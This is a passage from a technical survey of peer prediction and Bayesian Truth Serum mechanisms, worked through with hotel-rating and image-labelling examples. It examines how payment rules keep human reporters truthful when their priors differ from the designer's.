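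|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 36% to 83% | Lies | Truthful |
| Logarithmic | 37% to 84% | Lies | Truthful |
| Agreement, paid 1/prior | 48% to 89% | Truthful | Lies |
| Agreement, paid equally | None | Lies | Truthful |

None of these ranges contains all the others. Raising the threshold gives disappointed guests more room to be optimistic and satisfied guests less room to be pessimistic. Properness guarantees only that each forecast is best for someone who holds exactly that belief, so it does not determine where the threshold should go. A site that expects its guests to think better of hotels than it does should prefer a higher threshold. With more than two signals, the thresholds become boundaries between regions of belief. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) restates Frongillo and Witkowski's description of this.

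Under the quadratic rule, the optimist raises her expected score by only 0.008 if she lies and says "good", so even a slight preference for honesty might outweigh the gain. But if the site multiplies its payments to reward effort, it multiplies the gain from lying too.

### Can the designer find the right prior?

Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. A site could group its hotels by the percentage of favourable ratings each has received, and count how many fall into each group. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this does not explain where the honest ratings came from. If guests were honest without any incentive, the site does not need the method, and if they were not, it cannot learn the prior from their ratings. This is less of a problem for a site that can pay a few trusted inspectors to provide the first ratings.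 Their other objection, that all the guests would have to share the estimated prior, is harder to answer. The optimist lies because of her own beliefs, so she would lie even if the site's figure of 62.5% were exactly right.

Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives depend on the designer computing a posterior that the reporter would agree with if she had the same information and computing power. They argue that most reporters will trust an estimate based on a long history, and that a reporter who knows neither that history nor whose report will serve as the reference may be unable to tell which lie would help her. This is plausible for a complicated rating system but less convincing when there are only two answers, because a guest who thinks the site underrates its hotels can see that reporting "good" may help her. They also suggest letting reporters state their own priors, which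 a later section discusses.

A reporter can have the same problem even if she shares the assumed prior, when she notices something the report has no room for. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who dislikes a proposal but can tell that the computer scientists will like it. If the designer asks only for her own opinion and scores it against a computer scientist's, she may do better by reporting what she thinks he will say. Asking her to judge the proposal separately from each discipline's point of view removes the conflict, provided she knows nothing else that would help predict his report.

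The 1/prior rule can partly correct a wrong base rate. *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information* (Radanovic, 2016) describes such a mechanism, the *peer truth serum*, which takes the base rate from a published statistic instead of assuming it. Suppose all guests hold the beliefs 0.8 and 0.6, but the published rate of good stays is 0.5. Both beliefs are above 0.5, so everyone says "good" and the published rate rises. Once it passes 0.6, disappointed guests begin to tell the truth. If the published rate starts at 0.9, everyone says "bad" until it falls below 0.8. The false reports thus move the statistic towards the guests' prior, provided the guests share one.

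### Why no payment rule works for every prior

Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, prove that if reporters submit only their signals, a designer who does not know their prior cannot guarantee that truthful reporting is a strict equilibrium. This holds even if she can base each payment on everybody's reports. The proof assumes that reporters are risk neutral, share a prior and update it in the same way, and that different signals always lead them to different beliefs about a peer.

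The hotel example shows why. Suppose the site knows what share of guests each kind of hotel pleases but not what share of hotels are well run. In one city five hotels in six are well run, and a guest has a bad stay. In another only five in fourteen are, and a guest has a good stay. By Bayes' rule, each guest now thinks her hotel is as likely to be well run as not. Each therefore gives the same probability, 0.7, that another guest at her hotel will say "good".

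The two guests expect the same payment as each other for saying "good", and likewise for saying "bad", whatever formula the site uses and however many reports it compares. If "good" pays more, the first guest lies, and if "bad" pays more, the second does. If both answers pay the same, neither guest has a reason to tell the truth. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) gives the general explanation that two priors can lead to the same belief after different signals.

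Radanovic and Faltings's own proof does not rely on borderline beliefs. They first show that a formula that worked for all priors could be reduced, by averaging over the other reports, to one that compares each report with a single peer's. Then they swap the names of two signals. In the hotel example, the beliefs 0.8 and 0.6 require a threshold between those two numbers. In a city where bad stays are as common as good stays were before, a guest gives a probability of 0.8 that her peer had a bad stay if hers was bad, and 0.6 if hers was good. Her probabilities that the peer had a good stay are then 0.2 and 0.4, so the threshold must lie between 0.2 and 0.4. A single table of payments cannot have both thresholds. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, report reaching the same conclusion by a different proof, in a model with infinitely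 many respondents.

The theorem concerns *strict* incentives. A flat fee makes truthful reporting an equilibrium under every prior, but it does the same for every other way of reporting. The theorem also requires the formula to work for all priors, so it may not apply if the designer can rule some out. Radanovic and Faltings show that the equal payment for agreement works if each reporter thinks her own signal is the one her peer most likely observed. Their example is people in the same restaurant counting the customers. *Peer Truth Serum* notes that the reporters need not share a prior as long as this condition holds.

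Hotel guests do not satisfy this condition, since disappointed guests think their peers were probably pleased. They do satisfy the weaker condition that a guest thinks her peer is more likely to have observed a given signal if she observed it herself than if she observed a different one. Radanovic and Faltings prove that this weaker condition is not enough when each reporter gives only one signal. The designer needs more from each reporter, such as a prediction of the other reports or answers to many similar questions.

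### When everyone gives the same answer

So far each guest has expected her peer to be truthful. Suppose instead that she expects everyone else to say "good" whatever their stay was like. Under the quadratic rule she earns 0.96 for saying "good" and 0.84 for saying "bad", so she says "good" too. If she expects everyone else to say "bad", she earns 0.64 for saying "bad" and 0.36 for saying "good", so she says "bad". Both patterns are equilibria, which economists call *uninformative* because the reports contain no information about the hotel.

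Guests can also earn more by all giving the same answer than by reporting truthfully. Truthful guests earn 0.82 on average, but each would earn a certain 0.96 if everyone said "good". Under the 1/prior rule, truthful guests average 1.2, but each would earn 4 if everyone said "bad", because the rule pays more for agreement on a rarer answer.

Moderate disagreement about the prior can push guests towards such an equilibrium, because even a guest who shares the site's prior may lie if she expects others to. Suppose she has had a bad stay and thinks that a fraction λ of disappointed guests are optimists who will say "good" anyway. She then puts the probability of a "good" reference report at 0.6 + 0.4λ, which exceeds the quadratic threshold when λ is above a quarter, so she says "good" too. If every disappointed guest reasons this way, they all say "good". Under the 1/prior rule, the same happens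 when λ is above three-eighths.

Miller and colleagues propose some defences against collusion. The site can choose the reference report at random after the reports are in, and send an expert to check suspicious patterns. It can also subtract from each guest's payment the score of another guest whom her report does not affect, so that the payments sum to zero. Guests then earn nothing on average whether they all say "good" or all tell the truth. This removes the reward for colluding but leaves the uninformative equilibria in place. Some truthful guests will also lose money, so the site may need to collect a deposit from each guest beforehand.

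For two signals, Kong and colleagues instead work out all the equilibria of the method, then choose the scoring rule and modify the payments so that truthful reporting has a higher expected payoff than any other equilibrium. This helps guests choose among equilibria, but it does not protect against a wrong prior, because the construction assumes that the designer knows the common prior.

How often people settle on an uninformative equilibrium is an empirical question. Kong and colleagues describe an experiment by Gao and others on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, in which the designer knew the prior exactly. Participants reported truthfully more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. But the task took almost no effort, and the experimenters told participants the payoffs without explaining that truthful reporting was an equilibrium. Radanovic argues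 that coordinating on a false answer is unnatural for people who rarely interact, and cites a crowdsourcing study in which collusion did not appear to be a problem. He expects more trouble where the same people face the same mechanism repeatedly, as in the experiment by Gao and others.

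## How much disagreement a payment rule can tolerate, and what tolerance costs

In the hotel example, a guest told the truth whenever her belief about the other guest fell on the right side of a threshold. With three or more possible answers, a single threshold no longer describes her choice, so the designer needs to know which answer would pay a reporter best under each belief she could hold about her peer's report. *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* (Frongillo and Witkowski, 2017) works out exactly which divisions of the space of beliefs a payment rule can produce.

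### Cells in the space of beliefs

Suppose people label images a, b or c, and the designer pays each labeller according to her own label and one peer's. A labeller's belief u lists the probabilities that the peer reports each of the three labels. The payments for reporting s form another list, v, with one payment for each label the peer might report. Her expected payment for reporting s is the sum of the products of matching entries, written u · v, so it is linear in her belief. A report that is best under two beliefs is therefore best under any mixture of them, and the regions of beliefs where each report is best have flat borders between them.

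Frongillo and Witkowski prove that these regions always form a *power diagram*, and that some payment rule produces every power diagram. To draw one, give each report s a point v(s), called its site, and a number w(s), called its weight. A belief u belongs to the cell of the report with the smallest *power distance*:

‖u − v(s)‖² − w(s),

where ‖u − v(s)‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. If the weights are all equal, every belief goes to its nearest site. Raising one site's weight enlarges its cell by moving its borders outward without turning them.

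The proof takes little algebra. Written out, the power distance is

‖u‖² − 2 u · v(s) + ‖v(s)‖² − w(s).

Let the site v(s) be the list of payments for reporting s, and let w(s) = ‖v(s)‖², so that the last two terms cancel. The first term is the same for every report, so the report with the largest expected payment has the smallest power distance. Conversely, a designer who starts from a diagram can pay the entry of v(s) for the peer's report, minus ½‖v(s)‖², plus ½w(s).

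A payment rule is thus truthful for exactly those reporters whose belief after each signal lies inside that signal's cell. The reporters need not share a prior or know one another's beliefs, and each only has to expect her peer to report truthfully.

In one of Frongillo and Witkowski's examples, a labeller who sees a, b or c holds these beliefs about her peer:

| She sees | Peer reports a | Peer reports b | Peer reports c |
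|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Paying equally for agreement on any label fails, because a labeller who sees c thinks her peer most likely saw b, so she expects to earn more by reporting b. The quadratic rule works because it puts a site at each of the three beliefs, with equal weights, so the border between b and c runs halfway between their sites. The belief of a labeller who sees c can shift by up to 0.10 of probability from c to b before she prefers to report b.

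Flat borders are necessary but not sufficient. The border between two cells must also be perpendicular to the line joining their sites, and one set of sites must satisfy this for every border at once. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) gives a linear program that tests whether a proposed division is a power diagram. In a power diagram, the payments for two neighbouring reports differ by a positive multiple of the equation for their border. The program searches for multiples that are consistent across all the borders. If it finds them, it also returns the sites, which give the designer her payments. Otherwise, no payment rule is truthful for exactly those beliefs.

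The same picture applies when the designer knows only that the reporters' prior belongs to some set. For each signal, she collects every belief that a prior in the set could produce. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* states that a rule can be strictly truthful for every prior in the set exactly when some power diagram puts each signal's collection in a separate cell.

For the hotels, this condition limits the range of priors that any rule can cover. A good stay multiplies a guest's odds that the hotel is well run by 1.8, and a bad stay multiplies them by 0.2. Guests whose prior odds differ by a factor of nine can therefore reach the same belief after opposite stays, as the guests in two cities did. This means that the highest prior odds a threshold covers are nine times the lowest. The quadratic rule's range of 36% to 83% runs from odds of 5/9 to 5. Changing the payment rule moves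 the range but keeps this ratio the same, because the ratio depends on how much guests learn from a stay.

### Where to put the borders

The optimist and the pessimist of the last section thought that 86% and 43% of hotels were well run. Every rule in that section made one of them lie, but their odds differ by a factor of only about eight, which is close enough for a single rule to keep both truthful. The site can set a threshold of 0.725, which works for both, by paying 0.275 when both guests say "good", 0.725 when both say "bad", and nothing when they disagree. The incentives are weak, since the optimist after a bad stay and the pessimist after a good one would each lose only about 0.005 by lying.

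A site that doesn't know whether its guests are more optimistic or more pessimistic than it is would want to tolerate equal disagreement in both directions. The best threshold then depends on how the site measures disagreement. If it measures disagreement by the guest's belief about her peer, the quadratic rule's threshold of 0.70 is best, because it allows a shift of 0.1 after either kind of stay. The same threshold is best for prior odds, where it allows a factor of three each way. If the site instead uses the share of well-run hotels, a threshold of 0.70 allows guests to be 27 percentage points more pessimistic than the site but only 21 points more optimistic, while a threshold of 0.716 allows 23 points each way.

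Frongillo and Witkowski show how to compute the most tolerant rule for a general class of such measures. For straight-line distance between beliefs, the quadratic rule is the most tolerant, whatever the number of signals. No rule can tolerate deviations in every direction of more than half the distance between the two closest assumed beliefs, because their midpoint would have to lie in both cells. The quadratic rule reaches this limit because any belief within that distance of one assumed belief is farther from all the others. In the three-label example, the closest pair is b and c, so the 0.10 shift is the limiting case.

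Choosing the cells nearly determines the payments. Frongillo and Witkowski prove that if all the cells meet at one point where every probability is positive, only two changes to the payments leave the cells as they are. The designer can multiply every payment by the same positive number, or add an amount that depends only on the peer's report. She has only these two adjustments for strengthening the incentive to make an effort or keeping within a budget. If she guarantees truthfulness for a smaller set of beliefs, such as those of labellers who are more than 60% sure that their peer saw what they did, several different diagrams may fit and she has more choice.

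### The cheapest payments and their price

A designer who minimises her costs under an assumed prior may end up with no tolerance at all. Jurca and Faltings, in *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, study a site that pays buyers to review a product. Reviewing takes some effort, and a buyer may also gain something outside the site from a false review, such as a gift from the seller. The site chooses a payment for each pair of reports to

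minimise the expected payment to an honest reviewer,

subject to three conditions:

- after every signal, the truth pays more than any lie by at least the outside gain from that lie;
- an honest review pays at least the cost of writing it;
- no payment is negative.

In their example, the product is good with probability 0.8. Buyers have a high-quality experience 90% of the time with a good product and 20% of the time with a bad one. As fractions of the product's price, a review costs 0.01 to write and a lie brings an outside gain of 0.05. The cheapest scheme pays about 0.083 when both reviewers say "high", 0.15 when both say "low", and nothing when they disagree. It costs the site about 0.07 per review.

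A buyer who puts the chance of a good product at 0.82 instead of the assumed 0.8 has a reason to lie after a low-quality experience. She gives a 45% chance that the next buyer will report "high", where the site assumed 43%. Reporting "high" is now worth 0.087 to her, including the outside gain, while the truth is worth 0.082. The site had saved money by reducing the payments until a disappointed buyer with the assumed beliefs was indifferent between the truth and a lie. This put her assumed belief on the border of its cell, so any extra optimism makes lying worth more than the truth.

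Miller and colleagues suggested asking buyers for their priors, but this does not help if the site asks after the purchase. The disappointed buyer in this example can claim a prior of 0.11 and report "high". Jurca and Faltings calculate that she expects a payment of 0.176 for doing so, twice what she would get by stating both her prior and her experience truthfully. The site could ask before the purchase, but that would delay the sale and make reviewing more work.

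They instead require the conditions to hold for every prior within a set distance of the site's. They argue that a small range is enough for most buyers, because buyers who trust the site's published ratings will form their beliefs mainly from them. The next table gives the cheapest payments for the example when the buyer's prior may differ from 0.8 by up to the stated amount in either direction. The expected cost assumes that the site's prior is correct.

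| Tolerated difference in the prior | Both say "high" | Both say "low" | Expected cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.074 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.085 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.108 |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.197 |
| 0.18 | 1.33 | 5.64 | 1.64 |

Tolerating a little disagreement requires only slightly larger payments, but tolerating more requires much larger ones. Larger payments help because they make the outside gain of 0.05 from lying matter less. If lying brought no outside gain and reviewing took no effort, tolerance would cost nothing, since multiplying every payment by the same number doesn't move the threshold. But no payment can extend the range beyond about 0.183, because at that point the most optimistic buyer after a low-quality experience holds the same belief as the most pessimistic buyer after a high-quality one.

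Jurca and Faltings report a steeper rise. In 2,000 random problems with two to five signals, tolerating priors within 10 percentage points of the site's raised the average cost about tenfold. Part of the increase comes from their method, which finds the lowest and highest possible value of each probability that a buyer might give to a reference report, then imposes the conditions for every combination of these extremes. Many of these combinations are impossible because all the probabilities come from a single prior, so the constraints are stricter than necessary, as Jurca and Faltings acknowledge. The number of constraints also doubles with each additional signal, so the average computing time rose from 14 milliseconds for two signals to 798 for five.

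Their second method avoids the combinations by letting the buyer's belief after each signal lie anywhere within a straight-line distance ε of the assumed one. In the worst case, this reduces the advantage of the truth over a lie by ε times the length of the list of payment differences between the two reports. The condition becomes

assumed advantage − ε × length > outside gain.

Dividing by the length shows that the assumed belief must lie farther from the border than ε plus an allowance for the outside gain. This allowance shrinks as the payments grow. Solving the problem takes 45 milliseconds for five signals. The problem also covers private beliefs from other sources, such as a buyer's own view of how often good products disappoint. The cost again rises steeply as ε grows.

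### Accepting some lies

If the possible priors are too far apart for one rule to suit them all, the designer can still try several rules and keep the one that works. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2017) examines how many false reports she must accept while trying them. The reporters share a prior that the designer does not know, and they arrive in small groups. She pays each group by the peer truth serum, but replaces the published base rate with a reference frequency that she sets herself and can change from one group to the next.

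The hotel guests tell the truth only if that frequency is between 0.6 and 0.8, and otherwise all give the same answer. The site can measure how often guests disagree, even though it cannot tell which ones are lying. Two truthful guests at the same hotel disagree 30% of the time. When guests all give the same answer, the only disagreement comes from a few who answer at random. A site that tries frequencies of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would therefore see the most disagreement at 0.7.

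Choosing among the frequencies is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. A standard bandit algorithm tries a poor option less and less often as evidence accumulates. Radanovic and Faltings prove that with such an algorithm, the expected number of false reports grows only with the logarithm of the number of reporters. The share of false reports therefore tends to zero, and the distribution of reports approaches the distribution of signals. They also prove that no rule that collects only signals and relies on equally limited knowledge can achieve slower growth.

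The designer has to try frequencies close enough together that at least one falls in the truthful range. The result also applies to only one equilibrium, in which reporters tell the truth whenever truth-telling is an equilibrium and otherwise coordinate on leaving out at least one answer. If reporters switch between the two at different times, disagreement can peak at the wrong frequency. Radanovic and Faltings suggest paying two halves of a group at slightly different frequencies and penalising any frequency at which the amount of disagreement differs between the halves. None of this helps when reporters' priors differ from one another, because the method moves the threshold without widening the range it covers.

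### A margin that guarantees tolerance

In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) derive a tolerance from two numbers that a designer can read off her payment table. Their reporter can observe a signal at a cost c and then report it truthfully or lie, or she can guess without observing it. They prove that a designer who knows the prior can get truthful reports for an expected payment of exactly c, provided that different signals lead to sufficiently distinct beliefs. As with the reviewers, payments this low leave no room for error in the assumed prior.

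They therefore add a *margin* δ to each constraint, and look for the payments with the smallest cap κ:

minimise κ, subject to

- every payment lies between −κ and κ;
- after any signal, the truth has an expected payment of at least c + δ;
- after any signal, a lie has an expected payment of at most c − δ;
- a guess has an expected payment of at most −δ.

The designer computes these expectations under her assumed prior. The theorem says that the original constraints, without the margin, still hold for a reporter whose beliefs differ from the assumed ones by a total variation distance of up to

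δ / (2κ).

This distance must bound the difference in her belief about the peer after each signal, and also in her belief before she observes anything.

The proof compares two expectations of the same payment. They differ by the sum, over the peer's possible reports, of the difference in probability times the payment. No payment exceeds κ in size, and the absolute differences in probability sum to twice the total variation distance. So the expectation changes by at most 2κ times that distance, which is at most δ. A truthful report still earns at least c, a lie at most c, and a guess at most zero.

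Multiplying all the payments can raise this tolerance only up to a limit, because κ grows along with δ. A payment that averages at least c + δ must sometimes be at least c + δ, so κ is also at least c + δ and the tolerance is always below 1/2. Han and colleagues note that this agrees with the impossibility of a rule that works for every prior. For most priors the limit is far lower than 1/2, as their image-labelling example illustrates.

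For small disagreements, the extra cost is roughly proportional to the tolerance. If η is the total variation distance that the designer wants to tolerate, Han and colleagues bound the extra expected payment by an expression of the form

c · C₁η / (1 − C₂η).

The constants depend on the number of signals, the frequency of the most common signal, and how much beliefs differ from one signal to another. If two signals lead to nearly the same belief about the peer, both constants are large, so tolerating disagreement is expensive and the rule can tolerate only a little of it.

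### Labelling cats and tigers

In Han and colleagues' example, two people label images that are equally likely to show a cat or a tiger. Each labeller is right 90% of the time if she looks at the image, which costs her 0.1. She expects an honest peer to agree with her with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 if she looks and 0.5 if she doesn't.

The cheapest scheme pays 5/32 for agreement and charges 5/32 for disagreement. An honest labeller then expects (0.82 − 0.18) × 5/32 = 0.1, which equals her cost. If both labellers are right only 80% of the time, agreement falls to 68% and she expects 0.056, which is less than her cost, so she would rather not take part.

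Paying 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement costs the designer 0.64 per report and tolerates much larger errors. If both labellers have accuracy α, an honest report earns an average of (2α − 1)², which covers the labeller's cost as long as α is above about 66%. If one labeller stays at 90%, the other's accuracy can fall to about 56%.

The margin theorem still gives this rule no tolerance, because a guess earns exactly zero, which leaves no margin in the last constraint. That constraint is needed because guessing can be profitable. If 60% of the images show cats, 58% of honest reports say "cat", and someone who says "cat" every time without looking earns 0.16 per image.

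Subtracting 0.27 from every payment creates the margin. Agreement now pays 0.73 and disagreement costs the labeller 1.27. The expected payment for an honest report falls from 0.64 to 0.37, which is still 0.27 above the cost. A guess earns −0.27 on average, and a lie earns −0.91, well below its limit. This gives δ = 0.27, κ = 1.27 and a guaranteed tolerance of 0.27/2.54, or about 0.106. If 60% of the images show cats, always saying "cat" now loses an average of 0.11 per image.

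But the subtraction lowers the pay for truths, lies and guesses equally, so it makes taking part less attractive without changing which of them a labeller prefers. At 80% accuracy, an honest report under the new rule earns 0.09, slightly less than the cost of looking, so a labeller who is free to leave would leave. Under the original ±1 rule, she would stay. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee covers changes in her belief of up to 0.106, because the drop from 82% to 68% agreement is a change of 0.14.

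The theorem gives the ±1 rule no tolerance, but a direct calculation shows that it has some. If a labeller's beliefs are within η of the assumed ones, looking and reporting honestly earns her at least 0.54 − 2η after the cost, and guessing earns at most 2η, so honest work remains her best choice up to η = 0.135. The designer can therefore rely on the ±1 rule if she only needs labellers to look and report honestly, but she needs the subtraction if she also wants to be sure that guessers cannot make money.

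The linear program gives the best guaranteed rule for each level of tolerance. Because the labels are symmetric, each rule needs only one payment for agreement and one for disagreement.

| Guaranteed tolerance | Agreement | Disagreement | Expected payment at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.156 | −0.156 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.163 | −0.170 | 0.103 |
| 0.05 | 0.213 | −0.266 | 0.127 |
| 0.10 | 0.536 | −0.893 | 0.279 |
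| 0.106 | 0.73 | −1.27 | 0.37 |
| 0.12 | 8.1 | −15.6 | 3.85 |

Larger payments cannot raise the guaranteed tolerance above about 0.121, roughly a quarter of the general ceiling of 1/2. As with the reviewers, the cost rises almost in proportion to the tolerance at first, then grows without limit as the tolerance approaches that maximum.

Han and colleagues' general formula gives much looser guarantees than the linear program. For this example, it guarantees only tolerances below 0.032. At a tolerance of 0.01, it bounds the expected payment at 0.136 across all beliefs in the range, while the expected payment under the computed rule is at most 0.107. A designer with a particular payment problem should therefore solve the linear program instead of relying on the formula. Han and colleagues use the formula mainly to prove that an algorithm can learn the reporters' beliefs over many tasks, which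 a later section discusses.

### Between a known prior and no assumption at all

These methods all replace the single assumed belief with a set of possible ones. *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions* (Ollár and Penta, 2025) applies a general economic framework for this to decisions that depend on what several people privately know. For each thing a person might know, the designer lists the beliefs about the others that she thinks the person might hold. A payment scheme is incentive compatible under these *belief restrictions* if telling the truth is a best choice for a person with any of the listed beliefs, given that the others are truthful.

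If each list contains one belief, this is the original peer-prediction setting, where the designer knows the prior. At the other extreme, the designer assumes nothing, so each list contains every belief. If the reporter cares only about her pay, the designer can then use only payments that ignore the report, such as a flat fee. Jurca and Faltings' ranges and Han and colleagues' total variation distances lie between these extremes. The lists can also be less regular, which suits a designer who knows some features of the reporters' beliefs precisely and others not at all.

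Ollár and Penta show that, under mild conditions, a designer can make truthful reporting incentive compatible for any decision rule while knowing only how a person's expectation of some average varies with what that person privately knows. Suppose hotel guests rate their stays on a continuous scale from 0 to 10, and the site knows that a guest whose true rating is r expects other ratings to average 2.5 + r/2. The site can use this formula to convert each report into the corresponding forecast, then charge the guest the squared difference between the forecast and another guest's rating. Her expected charge is lowest when the forecast equals her own expectation, so she reports her true rating.

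Guests will report truthfully even if they disagree with the site, and with one another, about everything except the average. One may think that ratings cluster tightly and another that they are spread across the whole scale. But any disagreement with the site about the average leads a guest to misreport. If she expects other ratings to be half a point higher than the formula predicts, she will overstate her own by a full point. A single distance such as total variation doesn't capture this difference, because it counts a disagreement about the spread as heavily as one about the average.

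Ollár and Penta show that if the list of possible beliefs is the same whatever a person knows, information about beliefs cannot help the designer obtain the truth. Peer prediction also fails in that case, because no payment rule can put the same belief in two cells.

Their framework also explains why tolerance costs money. If the designer knows each person's exact belief, and these beliefs vary enough with people's private information, she can set payments that leave them no expected gain from that information. If she knows less, they typically keep some gain, which economists call an *information rent*, and it shrinks as her lists get shorter. Ollár and Penta prove this for people who have a stake in the decision and whose private information varies continuously, so their theorems do not give the size of the rent for a labeller choosing between two answers. In the image example, the labeller's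 rent is her expected payment minus the 0.1 it costs her to look. This rent is zero if the designer knows her belief exactly, 0.027 at a guaranteed tolerance of 0.05, and 0.179 at 0.10.

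## Mechanisms that ask for predictions instead of assuming a prior

So far, the designer has had to specify a prior, or a set of priors, before setting the payments. She cannot avoid this if she collects only answers, because no payment rule makes truthful answers strictly best under every prior. But she can also ask each hotel guest how many others will report a good stay, and use these forecasts in place of the 0.8 and 0.6 that the site assumed. The four payment rules below use this idea. All of them work without the designer knowing the prior, but only one lets every reporter have a different prior.

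### Paying for answers that are more common than people predict

Drazen Prelec of MIT published the *Bayesian Truth Serum* in 2004. It is meant for surveys about matters that nobody can check, such as opinions and private behaviour. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. Her score is the sum of two parts:

information score = ln(share who gave her answer ÷ average forecast for that answer)

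prediction score = sum over all answers of share × ln(her forecast ÷ share)

A respondent's prediction score is her forecast's logarithmic score minus an amount that her report does not affect, so a perfect forecast scores zero. Her information score is positive if her answer is "surprisingly common", meaning that the share of people who gave it is higher than the average forecast, which is the geometric mean of the respondents' forecasts.

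Suppose many guests of one hotel take part and share the prior from the earlier sections. A guest who had a good stay expects 80% of the others to say "good". She expects those 80% to forecast 0.8 for "good" and the rest to forecast 0.6, which averages 0.76. A guest who had a bad stay expects 40% of the others to say "bad" and their forecasts for "bad" to average 0.28. Each guest expects her own answer to be more common than the average forecast, because her stay is evidence that the other guests did not have when they made their forecasts.

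The information scores depend on what kind of hotel it is:

| Hotel | Guests who say "good" | Average forecast, "good" | Average forecast, "bad" | Score for saying "good" | Score for saying "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 90% | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.76 |
| Other | 50% | 0.69 | 0.28 | −0.33 | 0.57 |

A satisfied guest thinks there is a 75% chance that the hotel is well run, so she expects 0.03 for saying "good" and −0.43 for saying "bad". A disappointed guest thinks the chance is 25%, so she expects −0.21 for "good" and 0.24 for "bad".

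*"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) sets out the general result. The result assumes that respondents share a prior, update it by Bayes' rule and care only about their scores, and that different signals lead to different expectations about how others will answer. With infinitely many respondents, truthful answers and forecasts are then the only strict equilibrium, apart from equilibria in which everyone swaps the answer labels.

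In the truthful equilibrium, a respondent's total score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual distribution of answers, plus a constant that makes all the scores sum to zero. Satisfied guests give a 75% probability to the hotel being well run and disappointed guests give 25%, so if it is well run, their scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. Cvitanić and colleagues prove that if a survey is truthful for every common prior and its payoffs depend only on the probabilities that respondents give to the true state of the world, then under some smoothness conditions those payoffs must be logarithmic.

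Because better-informed respondents score higher, the method can also help find correct answers. In a survey that Prelec describes, 67% of respondents agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but respondents predicted that 77% would. This made "no", the correct answer, surprisingly common. For Columbia, South Carolina, 64% said "yes" and the prediction was 59%, so the surprisingly common answer was "yes", which is also correct.

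### The respondents still have to agree with one another

The site can now pay its guests without knowing their prior, but the proof still assumes they share one. Suppose the other guests all think 62.5% of hotels are well run, and one guest knows this but disagrees. With the scores in the table, she does better by saying "good" whenever she thinks her hotel has more than about a 50% chance of being well run.

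The optimist from the earlier sections, who thinks 86% of hotels are well run, still sees a 55% chance that hers is well run after a bad stay, so she says "good". The pessimist, who thinks only 43% are well run, raises that chance to 58% for her hotel after a good stay and tells the truth. A guest always tells the truth if her estimate of the share of well-run hotels is between 35% and 83%, almost the same range as for the quadratic rule. The range now depends on what the other guests believe instead of what the site assumes, but it is no wider.

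Cvitanic (2023) presents a later design called *choice-matching* and names the common prior among its "most controversial assumptions". Choice-matching pays a respondent partly for her own forecast and partly for the average forecast score of the others who gave the same answer. If everyone shares a prior, respondents with the same signal make the same forecast, so each expects to earn the most by giving the same answer as the others with her signal. But after a bad stay, the optimist puts the share of good stays at 0.72, which is closer to the satisfied guests' forecast of 0.8 than to the disappointed guests' 0.6. Under the quadratic rule she therefore expects to earn more by saying "good", as she did under the original peer-prediction method.

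### The serum with human respondents

Few respondents could work out these scores. In a 2012 survey about questionable research practices, John, Loewenstein and Prelec told respondents that truthful answers would increase a donation made on their behalf. They added that respondents did not need to understand the formula, and linked to the 2004 paper. Prelec calls this the "intimidation" method. It avoids the problem of differing priors if respondents believe the researchers. But the message would then work just as well with any formula, so a survey run this way cannot test whether the payments themselves make people truthful.

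Witkowski and Parkes cite a 2011 experiment in which Shaw, Horton and Chen compared several incentive schemes with inexpert raters on Mechanical Turk. The Bayesian Truth Serum produced the highest-quality responses. This suggests that people can give both their own answer and a prediction of others' answers, and that the scheme can improve their work, but it does not show that raters with unusual priors were truthful.

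Prelec also presents an unpublished survey of US voters by Olsson and colleagues. Each of its four waves had between 3,217 and 5,038 respondents, and 3,156 people took part in all four. Before an election, respondents gave the probabilities that they would vote and that they would choose each party, and made forecasts for their state and social circle. Afterwards they reported what they had done. Among the fifth of respondents with the lowest truth-serum scores, the stated probabilities predicted later behaviour poorly. This suggests that the scores can identify unreliable answers, but it doesn't show that they make answers more honest.

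### A version for three or more reporters

Prelec's theorem requires a large group, and the size needed depends on the prior, which the designer doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014), a corrected version of a 2012 conference paper, shows that Prelec's method can fail with three reporters.

Prelec's formula for finite groups adds one to the count of each answer to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With three guests, each comparison uses only one other guest's answer, so the share for "good" is 2/3 if that guest said "good" and 1/3 if not. That guest's forecast for "good" is 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The share is below the forecast in both cases, so even a satisfied guest does better to say "bad". If the others are truthful, a satisfied guest expects a higher score from the honest answer only when at least ten guests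 take part.

The robust version works for questions with two possible answers. Each guest again gives an answer and a forecast. To score her, the site takes a forecast y from one of the other guests and an answer x from another. It then shifts y by

δ = min(y, 1 − y),

upwards if she answered "good" and downwards if she answered "bad". Her payment is

S(y ± δ, x) + S(her own forecast, x),

where S is the quadratic rule. The payment for her own forecast is an ordinary proper score, so she reports it truthfully. Her answer affects only the payment for the shifted forecast.

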